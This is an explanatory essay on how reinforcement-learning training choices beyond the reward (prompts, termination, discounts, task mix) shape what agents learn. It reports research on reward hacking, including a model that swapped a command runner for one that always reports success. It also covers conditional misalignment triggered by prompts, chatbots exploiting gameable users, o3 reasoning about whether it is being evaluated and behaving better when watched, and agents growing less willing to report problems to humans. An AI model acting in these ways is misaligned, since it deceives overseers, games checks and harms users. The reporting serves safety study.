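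Evidence from other models is less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from requests to cheat to warnings against it. The model learned to cheat with all six, and soonest with the versions that favoured it. Models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved most often in the blackmail and framing scenarios, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. However, Golechha and colleagues trained only one model per prompt. They also used a penalty that kept each model close to its starting point, and later found that more misbehaviour could be expected without it.

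### When the prompt becomes a trigger

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may learn to misbehave only when it sees a similar prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how closely a model's behaviour can depend on the context of its training. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

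Inoculation prompts can create the same kind of dependence. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that can lead it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the model rarely claimed to be Hitler when the system prompt was empty, but almost always did when it contained that instruction. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The model seems to have responded to the instruction's familiar wording rather than its meaning.

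These experiments used supervised training on answers from other sources, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they then tested it on other subjects with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With harmless or opposite variants of the prompt, they found no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

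A developer can therefore eliminate misbehaviour on standard tests while leaving it in conversations that resemble training. Inoculation may still be worthwhile, since it usually makes misbehaviour rarer overall. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes including a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the unwanted one, under varied prompts that don't ask for the latter. This reduced leakage and helped the models keep the desired behaviour. Anyone who explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour could still get it, although a variant of the method could largely restrict it to people who knew a password.

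### Cheating that did not spread

Anthropic's models had learned about the tricks before they used them, either from the prompt or from documents. In 2026, another group of researchers used reinforcement learning alone, without such prompts or documents, to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied programming environments where cheating was possible. The models discovered the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS even learned to replace the program that runs commands with one that always reports success.

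The cheating carried over to some new environments, mostly those similar to the training environments. But scores stayed close to zero on all but one of Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour, and Kimi sometimes failed that one before training too. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, with a prompt that condemned cheating as a sign of a broken, misaligned model. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, but their wider misbehaviour did not increase.

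Several differences might account for this result:

- Hints and documents present the tricks as examples of "reward hacking", a term with bad associations. A model that finds a trick by trial and error may learn it as just another technique.
- The environments required many different tricks. This may have taught the models a set of techniques instead of a general idea of themselves as cheats. But Anthropic's environments were probably varied too.
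- The models' earlier training may have weakened the link between cheating and bad character. Golechha and colleagues also found less spread in the larger GPT-OSS model. However, both Kimi and GPT-OSS did become broadly misaligned when researchers trained them to imitate insecure code.
- The training may have been too short or poorly tuned. The researchers had particular difficulty training Kimi.

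The first explanation is directly about observations, and it fits the replication by Jose and Stastny, where hints in the prompt were enough for misbehaviour to spread. But that replication used a different model and different environments. A better test would train one model in the same environments with and without hints, and compare runs that end up cheating equally often.

### The model's role and its user

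Prompts also describe roles and people. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied how such descriptions affect what a chatbot learns from user satisfaction. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. Half of the users in each environment were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer would please them, and the other half preferred sound advice. In the paper's example of a harmful answer, a 23-year-old who wants to work as a model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot encourages it.

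Another language model predicted each user's satisfaction, which served as the reward. A separate judge scored how far each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political environment, agreed with the user's ideology. Eshuijs and colleagues measured exploitation as the difference between this score for gameable and other users, taking its highest value during training. They then checked how exploitation varied with model size, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

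| | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's role | Therapist | General assistant | General assistant |
| How it can recognise a gameable user | The prompt describes the user as vulnerable | The user's writing style | The user's writing style |
| Correlation of size with exploitation | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two environments. Therapy Talk and Action Advice are quite similar, since in both a user is considering something harmful, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. When they presented the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Also describing the user as vulnerable moved the correlation between model size and exploitation slightly closer to the one in Therapy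 Talk, but the results varied a lot. The two correlations were close only after they also removed the differences in writing style.

They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as a therapist's role, but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval. Scores on a standard sycophancy test support this. Models that did well on the test exploited users much less in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87), but not in Therapy Talk, where they didn't need to infer what the user wanted. Most other safety tests did not predict exploitation.

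The protection in Therapy Talk seems to come from safety training and not from size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Safety training helps by making harmful answers rare, which leaves few for the reward to reinforce. In these experiments, each model received about 300 messages from gameable users and wrote five answers to each. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time will give at least one to about 15 of the 300 messages, while a model that does so 0.01% of the time will probably give none. A prompt that makes the model more cautious can therefore keep a harmful strategy from being reinforced.

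It also helps that the chatbots could please gameable users without harming them. For example, in both advice environments, answers that asked the user a question tended to earn more reward. When safe and harmful strategies earn similar rewards, the prompt can influence which one the model settles on. But you can't tell how robust a model's caution is from its first answers. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters started with no measurable exploitation, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting users more than the models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion.

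The step-by-step changes don't completely isolate the effect of the chatbot's observations. When Eshuijs and colleagues presented the chatbot as a therapist, they made the same change in the prompt of the model that predicted satisfaction, so the reward may have changed too. All the users were simulated, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The correlations compare larger and smaller models and don't measure how safe any of them would be as a therapist.

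### Reasoning about the training environment

A capable model may also look for cues that nobody put in the prompt on purpose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies models that reason about how an environment scores or monitors them. It calls this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game. One model, told not to use code for a calculation, reasoned about whether anyone could see that it had used code.

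During one part of its training, the share of answers to alignment tests in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not yet had any safety training, and it had not trained on tests of this kind. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model increasingly searched its environment for a program that might be grading it.

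A small change to a test's incentives affected how often the model reasoned about the evaluation. When the prompt said that the model was being evaluated and that a score above some threshold would prevent its deployment, this reasoning became much more common during training. There was no such increase when the prompt said that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment.

Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and it occurred alongside both good and bad behaviour. The danger is that a model may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Suppose a model follows the rules whenever it believes it is being monitored, and it believes this in 99% of tests but only 60% of real use. It could break the rules in at most 1% of tests but up to 40% of real use. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's example, a model used by a customer with sensitive data might conclude that nobody is recording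 what it does. As in CoinRun, a correct reward in training doesn't rule this out, because a model that cares about the rules and one that cares about being checked can earn the same return during training.

Golechha and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in a much smaller model. One of their cheating Olmo models misbehaved less when they told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to behave well. The differences and samples were small, so they don't put much weight on the result.

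Further training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can get through alignment training by adjusting its idea of what the environment rewards, without adopting the intended motives. They compared the model before its safety training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
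|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high score prevents deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In a third test, with an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success with the falsified log came from the model learning to be honest or learning to stop writing down its thoughts about being checked. Penalising these thoughts directly might only teach a model to hide them.

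Metagaming that the model puts into words appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

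## Could all of this be written into the reward instead?

Someone who thinks the reward function expresses all of the designer's intent could argue that the other channels are also forms of reward. A termination rule, for instance, works like giving zero reward at every later step. If every channel had an equivalent in the reward, a careful designer could put all the intent there and treat everything else as engineering.

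### What the reward hypothesis requires

The principle behind this reply is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories.

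Four of the conditions come from the classic theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles and can't be circular. Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not change which one is better. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition is about time. Suppose the designer prefers history A to history B by some amount. If the same step t is added before both, the preference must shrink to γ(t) times that amount, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. A goal meets all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ give every history a value that follows the rule

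u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. The theorem therefore yields a reward and a discount together, and a designer who gets r right and γ(t) wrong has stated a different goal. It also covers termination, because nothing after step t counts when γ(t) is 0. For a given γ(t), the rewards are unique except for their scale. Doubling them all is harmless, but adding 1 to each can change the goal, as the survival bonus did for simulated walkers.

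Limits on an average break the condition about mixing. Say a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while causing at most 1 unit of damage a day on average. Plan A earns 5 a day and causes no damage. Plan B earns 10 and causes 2 units, so the designer has to prefer A. Now suppose the robot stays in its garage on half the days, earning nothing and causing no damage. Plan B then averages 5 with 1 unit of damage, which is within the limit, while plan A averages only 2.5, so the designer now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single reward can represent such goals in general. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises the same objection for biological goals, which it describes as minimum criteria.

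### A task that no ordinary reward can express

Rewards in practice usually depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express some tasks. In one example, an agent should take a different action in each of two states. For instance, a robot might alternate between two rooms and put a parcel on a red or a blue shelf in each. The designer wants a different colour in each room but doesn't care which room gets which.

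The return of a policy is f(colour in room 1) + g(colour in room 2), where f and g add up the discounted rewards from each room. Whatever the rewards are,

[f(red) + g(blue)] + [f(blue) + g(red)] = [f(red) + g(red)] + [f(blue) + g(blue)]

The left side is the total return of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, some unacceptable policy must earn at least as much as an acceptable one. The task also breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, since the better colour in the second room depends on the previous step. The designer can solve the problem by adding the last colour to the state and rewarding a change of colour, but this changes the state as well as the reward.

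Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks still cannot be expressed even if the designer can choose γ along with the reward. They showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will work before writing the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward makes that policy the best. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others is enough. But the designer would have to know the right action in every state, which would leave little to learn. Skalse and Abate also think a reward should do more than make the right policy the best. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the others correctly too. They show that rewards usually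 can't do this for instructions such as always being able to return to the start, which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

### Converting the channels

Several channels do have an equivalent in the state or the reward:

| Channel | Equivalent | What the conversion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Termination rule | After the event, the agent stays in an extra state where every reward is 0 | An extra state |
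| Time limit that is part of the task | Every reward after step T is 0 | A clock in the state, which the agent can observe |
| Discount factor, as a risk | On each step, the agent moves to the zero-reward state with probability 1 − γ | An extra state |
| Discount factor, as smaller rewards | The reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ | A reward that depends on the step number |
| Discount factor, best policies only | A new reward for a different γ (formula below) | The best possible value of every state |
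| How often a level comes up | Every reward in the level is multiplied by a constant | The level has to come up sometimes |
| Levels that never come up | None | |
| Observations | None | |
| Curriculum | None | |

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, handles termination without the extra state. The agent moves straight from the end of one episode to the start of the next, and the discount for that step is 0. The zero must be attached to the step rather than to the state it leads to. In White's example, an agent in a row of three squares receives a reward of -1 per step, and moving right from the third square ends the task and returns the agent to the first. If the discount were 0 for every arrival at the first square, stepping left from the second square would also end the task.

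In principle, a time limit can be written into the reward just as easily. In the Last Moment problem, where the agent should jump on the tenth step, the designer can keep the simulation running and set all penalties after that step to 0. The agent still needs a clock to time the jump. If a limit is only a training aid, the designer doesn't need to write it into the reward.

The two exact conversions of the discount factor preserve every policy's expected return, but they complicate learning or the reward. For example, if the reward shrinks over time, the same square is worth less at step 100 than at step 1, so an algorithm that estimates values needs to know the step number.

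### A new reward for a different discount

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a conversion that needs no clock. Let V(s) be the best possible value of state s under the original reward and discount. For a new discount γ′, the reward

R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · max E[V(next state)]

has exactly the same optimal policies, where the maximum is over the available actions.

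Suppose an agent at a fork can step left onto a square worth 1, or right onto an empty square and then onto one worth 1.5. Either way, the episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the empty square has a value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so going right is better, but with γ = 0.5 its value drops to 0.75 and going left is better. To make an agent with γ′ = 0.5 go right, the formula puts a reward of 1.35 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.6 on the empty square, which restores the square's value to 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35.

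The designer needed the value 1.35 to calculate the 0.6, so they had to solve the task before writing the reward. The new reward may also fail in other levels. If the far square is worth only 0.9, the original agent with γ = 0.9 goes left, because 0.81 is less than 1, but an agent with γ′ = 0.5 that still receives 0.6 for the empty square goes right, because 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. The designer would have to recalculate the reward for every level, whereas the original γ works in all of them.

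### The discount as part of the task

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a fixed discount can't represent every reasonable set of preferences. In his main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. The designer values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and also assigns values to several routes that switch between paths. With γ = 0.9, rewards that give the best plans their correct values make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the designer's ranking of the two. The same reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1.

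Pitis starts from seven conditions on rational preferences and derives a discount that can differ for each state and action. The discount can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ, some reward gives the optimal policy its correct value and keeps it optimal. An agent that always found the best policy would therefore not need the variable discount. But a real agent may learn a suboptimal policy, and the cliff example shows that this fixed-γ reward can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order.

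White's argument is more practical. A single environment can host many tasks, so White separates the rules of the environment from the task. The task consists of the policies under consideration, a reward, a discount for each transition and an "interest" in each state, which specifies how much performance from that state matters. In an ordinary training setup, the discount and the interest would be implicit channels for intent.

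White demonstrates the effect with a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step costs 1, except for a successful pick-up or drop-off. Turning costs extra, and twice as much with the passenger on board. White kept the rewards the same and changed the discount around the pick-up:

- With a discount of 0.1 on the pick-up step and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi approached the passenger from a direction that saved turns later. The trip cost 7.7.
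- With a discount of 0 on that step, the taxi took the cheapest route to the passenger and ignored the turns that followed. The trip cost 8.
- With a discount of 0 attached to the state of being at the pick-up point with the passenger, the taxi never made the delivery. It kept driving away and coming back, because each return cut off all later costs.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 has no meaning until the designer has also decided how rewards combine over time and how the totals relate to preferences between policies. On this view, the discount factor is part of the statement of the goal, even if engineers often adjust it to make training more stable.

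### What does not convert

The training distribution can be only partly written into the reward. A level adds Λ(λ) · V(π; λ) to the objective, so multiplying its rewards by 100 has the same effect on the objective as drawing it 100 times as often. A level that makes up 0.1% of training would then carry about 9% of the total weight. But the agent would still meet it only once in 1,000 episodes, so learning would depend on rare, very large updates. The designer would also have to know which levels deserve the extra weight, which regret-based selection tries to identify automatically. Scaling the rewards of a level that never comes up has no effect, because its share of training is zero.

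Changing the reward can't replace changing what the agent observes, because the reward can depend on information that isn't available to the policy. Bowling and colleagues explicitly allow the designer to observe more than the agent and to calculate rewards from those observations. But if the maze robot can't see inside a room, no penalty can make it enter only when the room is empty.

A curriculum changes how the learner reaches a policy but not the final objective. Abel and colleagues note that rewards both define the task and leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it, but they deliberately study only the first role. Because rewards can also guide learning, extra rewards can replace some curricula. Instead of starting the robot near the exit and moving the start back in stages, a designer could reward it for getting closer.

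The designer can often write the preference behind a curriculum into the reward, for example as a penalty for entering a room where people work. But this replaces the curriculum without reproducing its effect on the learner.

### A reward as evidence of intent

By contrast, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind.

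*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who trains a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to account for it in the reward. If the robot later meets lava and takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through.

The method asks how likely Alice would have been to write her reward if she really wanted something else. Let w be a possible set of true weights, one for each type of terrain, and let φ be the average number of squares of each type that a robot following her stated reward crosses in training. Then

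P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ)

where β is a measure of how good Alice is at choosing rewards. In training, the count for lava is 0, so the weight on lava is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the probability. Her reward is equally good evidence for a designer who hates lava, one who loves it and one who doesn't care.

Suppose reaching the target adds 1 to the reward and crossing each dirt square subtracts 0.1. A short path crosses five dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses nine dirt squares.

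| Possible true weight on lava | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the stated reward | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −10 | −19.5 | 0.1 |
| +10 | 20.5 | 0.1 |

A robot that takes the reward literally uses the first row and crosses the lava. Uncertainty alone doesn't stop it, because the short path still averages 0.5 if the three weights are equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that the robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

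"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The problem was much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

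Another version of the test resembles CoinRun. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The stated reward could rely on either sensor without changing the robot's behaviour in training. The robot allowed for both possibilities and went to a target that both sensors recognized.

This method requires a robot that knows what its training environment was like and can plan with several possible rewards. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. A model-free agent can't use this method, because training has already turned the reward into a policy. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same idea to the design process. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method treats each as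 evidence about a common true reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to find one formula that works everywhere at the first attempt.

### Is the reward the only channel for intent?

In model-free learning, the claim that a designer can convey intent to the agent only through the reward is nearly right as a description of the formal objective. Once the designer has fixed everything else, only the reward makes one policy better than another. Termination rules, time limits and discounts can also be expressed through the reward, provided that the designer can enlarge the state.

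The reward alone does not determine trained behaviour. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often learned to run to that end rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a few training levels made this failure far less common, although the reward stayed the same. Rewriting the reward could not have separated the two goals while the coin stayed at the right-hand end of every level.

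For a walker that needs more practice at keeping its balance, it is fair to say that the reward contains the intent and the levels only help the agent learn it. The same can't fairly be said of the CoinRun agent, which had learned all it could from the reward in those levels.

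## Why are these choices rarely audited as specification?

Engineers who train robots know that these choices matter, because much of their work goes into them. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue that the main obstacle to training robots for new tasks is the manual design of the training environment, not the learning algorithm. They divide this work into modelling and shaping.

Modelling means copying part of the real world, such as a few dishwashers loaded in different ways, into a simulator and adding a statement of the task. Shaping means changing the resulting environment so that an agent can learn from it, for example by giving rewards more often, making observations more convenient or ending failed attempts early. The agent trains in the shaped environment, and the engineer then tests it in unshaped ones. If the shaping has led the agent away from the task, its test score should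 be low.

On this view, only modelling defines the task, so nobody needs to review shaping as a statement of intent. But a shaping choice can also define the task. Park and colleagues count it as shaping to end an episode when a humanoid's torso drops too low, yet this rule expresses the intent that the humanoid shouldn't fall. Their unshaped environments still have a time limit, which they call "fairly environment agnostic", but a time limit can change which policy is best. If the test uses the same limit as training, the test score won't reveal this.

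### Undoing one choice at a time

To show how much shaping contributes, Park and colleagues used three simulated tasks from the published collection IsaacGymEnvs. In AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object; in Humanoid, a two-legged body learns to move forward; and in Anymal, a four-legged robot follows speed commands. For each task, they replaced one design choice with its plainest version, trained a new agent and tested it in the fully unshaped environment. The plainest reward scores only the task itself, the plainest actions are raw motor torques, and the plainest observation is the simulator's entire internal state.

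| What they undid | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Designed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Designed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied start states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | | −2,516 |

The humanoid kept 69% of its score without the shaped reward, but only 9% without early termination and nothing without the designed observations. The simulator's full state should contain at least as much information as the designed observations, so the humanoid probably failed without them because the task became too hard to learn, not because a different policy became best.

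The pattern doesn't hold for Anymal, which did about as well without early termination and slightly better without varied start states. The paper's text, however, says that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks. The table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so these small differences may be due to chance.

The hand's score more than tripled when it trained with a single goal. That would make sense if the unshaped test also had a single goal, though the same change badly hurt Anymal's performance. But a designer who wants a hand that can turn an object to any position would not prefer one that has practised only one position, whatever its score. The test measures performance, and Park and colleagues state that they presume the task is already defined. Their results are good evidence that choices other than the reward can decide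 whether training works, but they don't show whether a designer would endorse the resulting behaviour.

### How the choices escape review

Researchers list many of these choices as hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm. Even Reda and colleagues, whose paper is about environment design, list their discount factor of 0.99 in a table of hyperparameters, with the learning rate and the batch size. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, gives the mix of training tasks in one sentence, just before the batch size. The mix is 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following context.

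This matters because people usually choose hyperparameters by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score. That is sensible for a learning rate, which has no meaning in the task, but riskier for action repeat, the number of time steps for which an agent repeats each action. Reda and colleagues say many algorithms have treated action repeat as a simple hyperparameter. In their tests, Walker2D and Hopper agents learned best when they chose a new action at every step, and a humanoid agent learned best when it repeated each action three or four times. The discount γ applies per action, not per second, so tuning action repeat for a better score also changes how far ahead the agent looks, unless the engineer adjusts γ to match.

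Many researchers never face these choices, because they use benchmarks in which someone has already made them. Park and colleagues object that such benchmarks hide the real difficulty of a task, and that many papers describe the final environment but not a procedure for arriving at it. Researchers have a good reason to leave a benchmark alone, because they can't compare algorithms if each group uses its own termination rule. But a setting chosen for convenience can then last for years. DQN clipped every Atari reward to between −1 and 1 so that one set of hyperparameters would work for all games. Castro points out that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Clipping is still the default in all the libraries that Castro compared.

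Defaults make the choices even less visible. Castro lists 19 options that affect how an agent interacts with an Atari game, including whether losing a life ends the episode and how long an episode can last. The default limit is 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. A researcher who never looks at these options still trains an agent under one combination of them.

A harmful setting can go unnoticed if the evaluation uses it too. The walker that Reda and colleagues trained from nearly identical starting poses scored 2,459 when tested from those same poses. Its weakness appeared only when they started it from other poses, which the standard benchmark doesn't do. Castro recommends tuning algorithms on one set of Atari games and testing them on another, but reports that this has become less common. The discount factor is a partial exception, because Atari researchers train with a discount and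 report scores without one. Castro thinks this difference may work as a kind of test but deserves more thought than it gets.

With language models, these choices may be split among several organizations. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training environments, and described an emerging industry that supplies the labs with tasks. Xiaomi combined its own coding tasks with others from public sources and licensed vendors. The builder of an environment typically writes the instructions, supplies the tools and decides what ends a task, while the developer who trains the model sets the discount factor and decides how often each environment comes up. Neither necessarily checks how their choices combine.

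*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model diagnoses faulty AI training jobs. The target score for a mid-tier model was 0.60 to 0.75, so that the tasks would be neither too easy nor impossible. This range suits learning, but it doesn't reflect how often each fault occurs in real jobs, and a developer with a stronger model will face a different level of difficulty. None of these sources documents a problem that was missed because the work was divided, so division of work is the explanation with the weakest support.

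The effort that auditing takes may explain more of why it is rare. Park and colleagues searched for good environments by changing one kind of choice at a time. They found several designs that no single change could improve, and these differed in two to four kinds of choice. They also had a GPT-4-based method design parts of the Anymal environment. It scored between 0.967 and 0.986 when it designed only one of the reward, the observations or the actions, compared with 0.973 for human engineers. When it designed the reward and the observations together, it scored 0.196. An auditor who reviews each choice separately could therefore miss problems that come from the combination.

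A developer has to train a language model again to find out what a different task mix would teach it. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. Experiments on smaller models cost less, but smaller models may respond differently. By contrast, a developer can often find a fault in a grader just by submitting a wrong answer.

### What audits of language-model environments look for

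Developers do audit their environments, mainly to check whether a model can earn reward without doing the task. Epoch AI's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key sign of quality.

Zarov and colleagues, who trained a language model to work as a team of agents, audited their 147 environments throughout training. They ran a round of checks every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. In total they merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. The most widespread fault was leakage, since 60 environments revealed some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback or error messages. They also found these kinds of fault:

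- The model could recover a solution from elsewhere in its surroundings (14 environments).
- It could hand over to an existing tool the work it was supposed to do itself (15).
- It could earn much of the score by always giving the same answer (16).
- The grader made mistakes or the task was broken (34).

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept a wrong solution. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that judges a model's code change by whether it passes a set of tests. A language model searched for changes that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the reference solution. The measured rate therefore depends on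 the model doing the search as well as on the tests.

Wrong solutions were less common in data that developers had used for training. Rajan ran 873 solutions from the training set of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. About 19% gave a different result from the reference in a case that the task described. A language model judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, and judged 6.9% of all the solutions wrong. The rate of wrong solutions was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third, but no person labelled these cases.

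Xiaomi screens tasks before training. For coding tasks, one agent makes four attempts, and another judges whether those that passed were really correct and those that failed were wrong. The developers also delete leftover files that could reveal the solution, and run the tests eight times to catch unstable results. A further agent then searches the environments for exploits until it finds no more. During training, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

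Smaller projects check similar things. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments based on Indian office work, runs a scripted reference agent, which should get full marks, and agents that read nothing, which should solve at most a quarter of the tasks. It also tests every task for leaks. These checks can catch a bad grader, but a perfect score from the reference agent doesn't show whether the episodes are long enough or the mix of tasks is right.

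### Horizons, task mix and framing

None of these audits systematically examines what behaviour the time limits, task mix or framing encourage, but several briefly address these choices while checking for other faults.

Zarov and colleagues treated problems with how episodes end as software faults. In 24 environments, a submission that the grader couldn't assess ended the episode, so they changed the rule to let the agent continue. Another 48 environments graded repeat submissions, which the team disabled. Both repairs probably improved the environments, but they also affect what the agent learns to prioritize. The first gives it less reason to avoid formatting mistakes, and the second gives it more reason to check its work before submitting. Whether a designer wants either effect depends on the job, because a programmer can usually run the tests again, but someone who sends a payment usually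 can't take it back.

A crash also ends an episode. Zarov and colleagues found failures that killed sessions in 49 environments. They warn that if an environment reports a crash as a score of zero, training treats the zero as a real result. If large files cause the crashes, for example, the agent may learn to avoid large files.

They also deliberately used a time limit to express a preference for parallel work. Their reward doesn't depend on how long a task takes, so it alone gives a team no reason to work in parallel. With a deadline, a team benefits from working in parallel whenever that earns more reward before time runs out. They explain this reasoning in detail and tested the trained model on long tasks with a 12-hour limit, more than twice the longest limit in training. However, these tests measured task scores, and the audit didn't cover side effects of the deadline.

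Separate safety tests showed a change that grader checks would not have revealed. In two of three scenarios, agents became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on, although they almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training didn't reward such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. The choice of tasks could also have contributed, as could the deadline, since writing a report takes time away from the task.

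In the same audit, Zarov and colleagues treated some problems with the mix of test cases as grader faults. In one graphics task, the program was supposed to report a failure in 93% of the visible test cases of a certain type. The three best programs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of their score came from always reporting a failure. The best program that didn't use this shortcut scored 0.37. For most faults of this kind, the researchers changed the scoring so that a constant answer earns almost nothing. A more balanced set of cases would have been another solution.

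Xiaomi uses a scheduler to keep its task mix constant. The average duration of an attempt differs by a factor of 66 across its 25 task sources, so quick tasks could easily crowd out slow ones. The scheduler prevents this by starting more attempts at the slow tasks. But the target mix is an input to the scheduler, and Xiaomi doesn't report how a model trained on half as much coding would behave.

Framing gets more attention, perhaps because an auditor can compare a task's description with its tests. Xiaomi removes tests that enforce requirements missing from the description. Rajan found 15 cases in which a model's solution followed the description more closely than the reference solution did. An auditor has nothing comparable to check a time limit or a task mix against.

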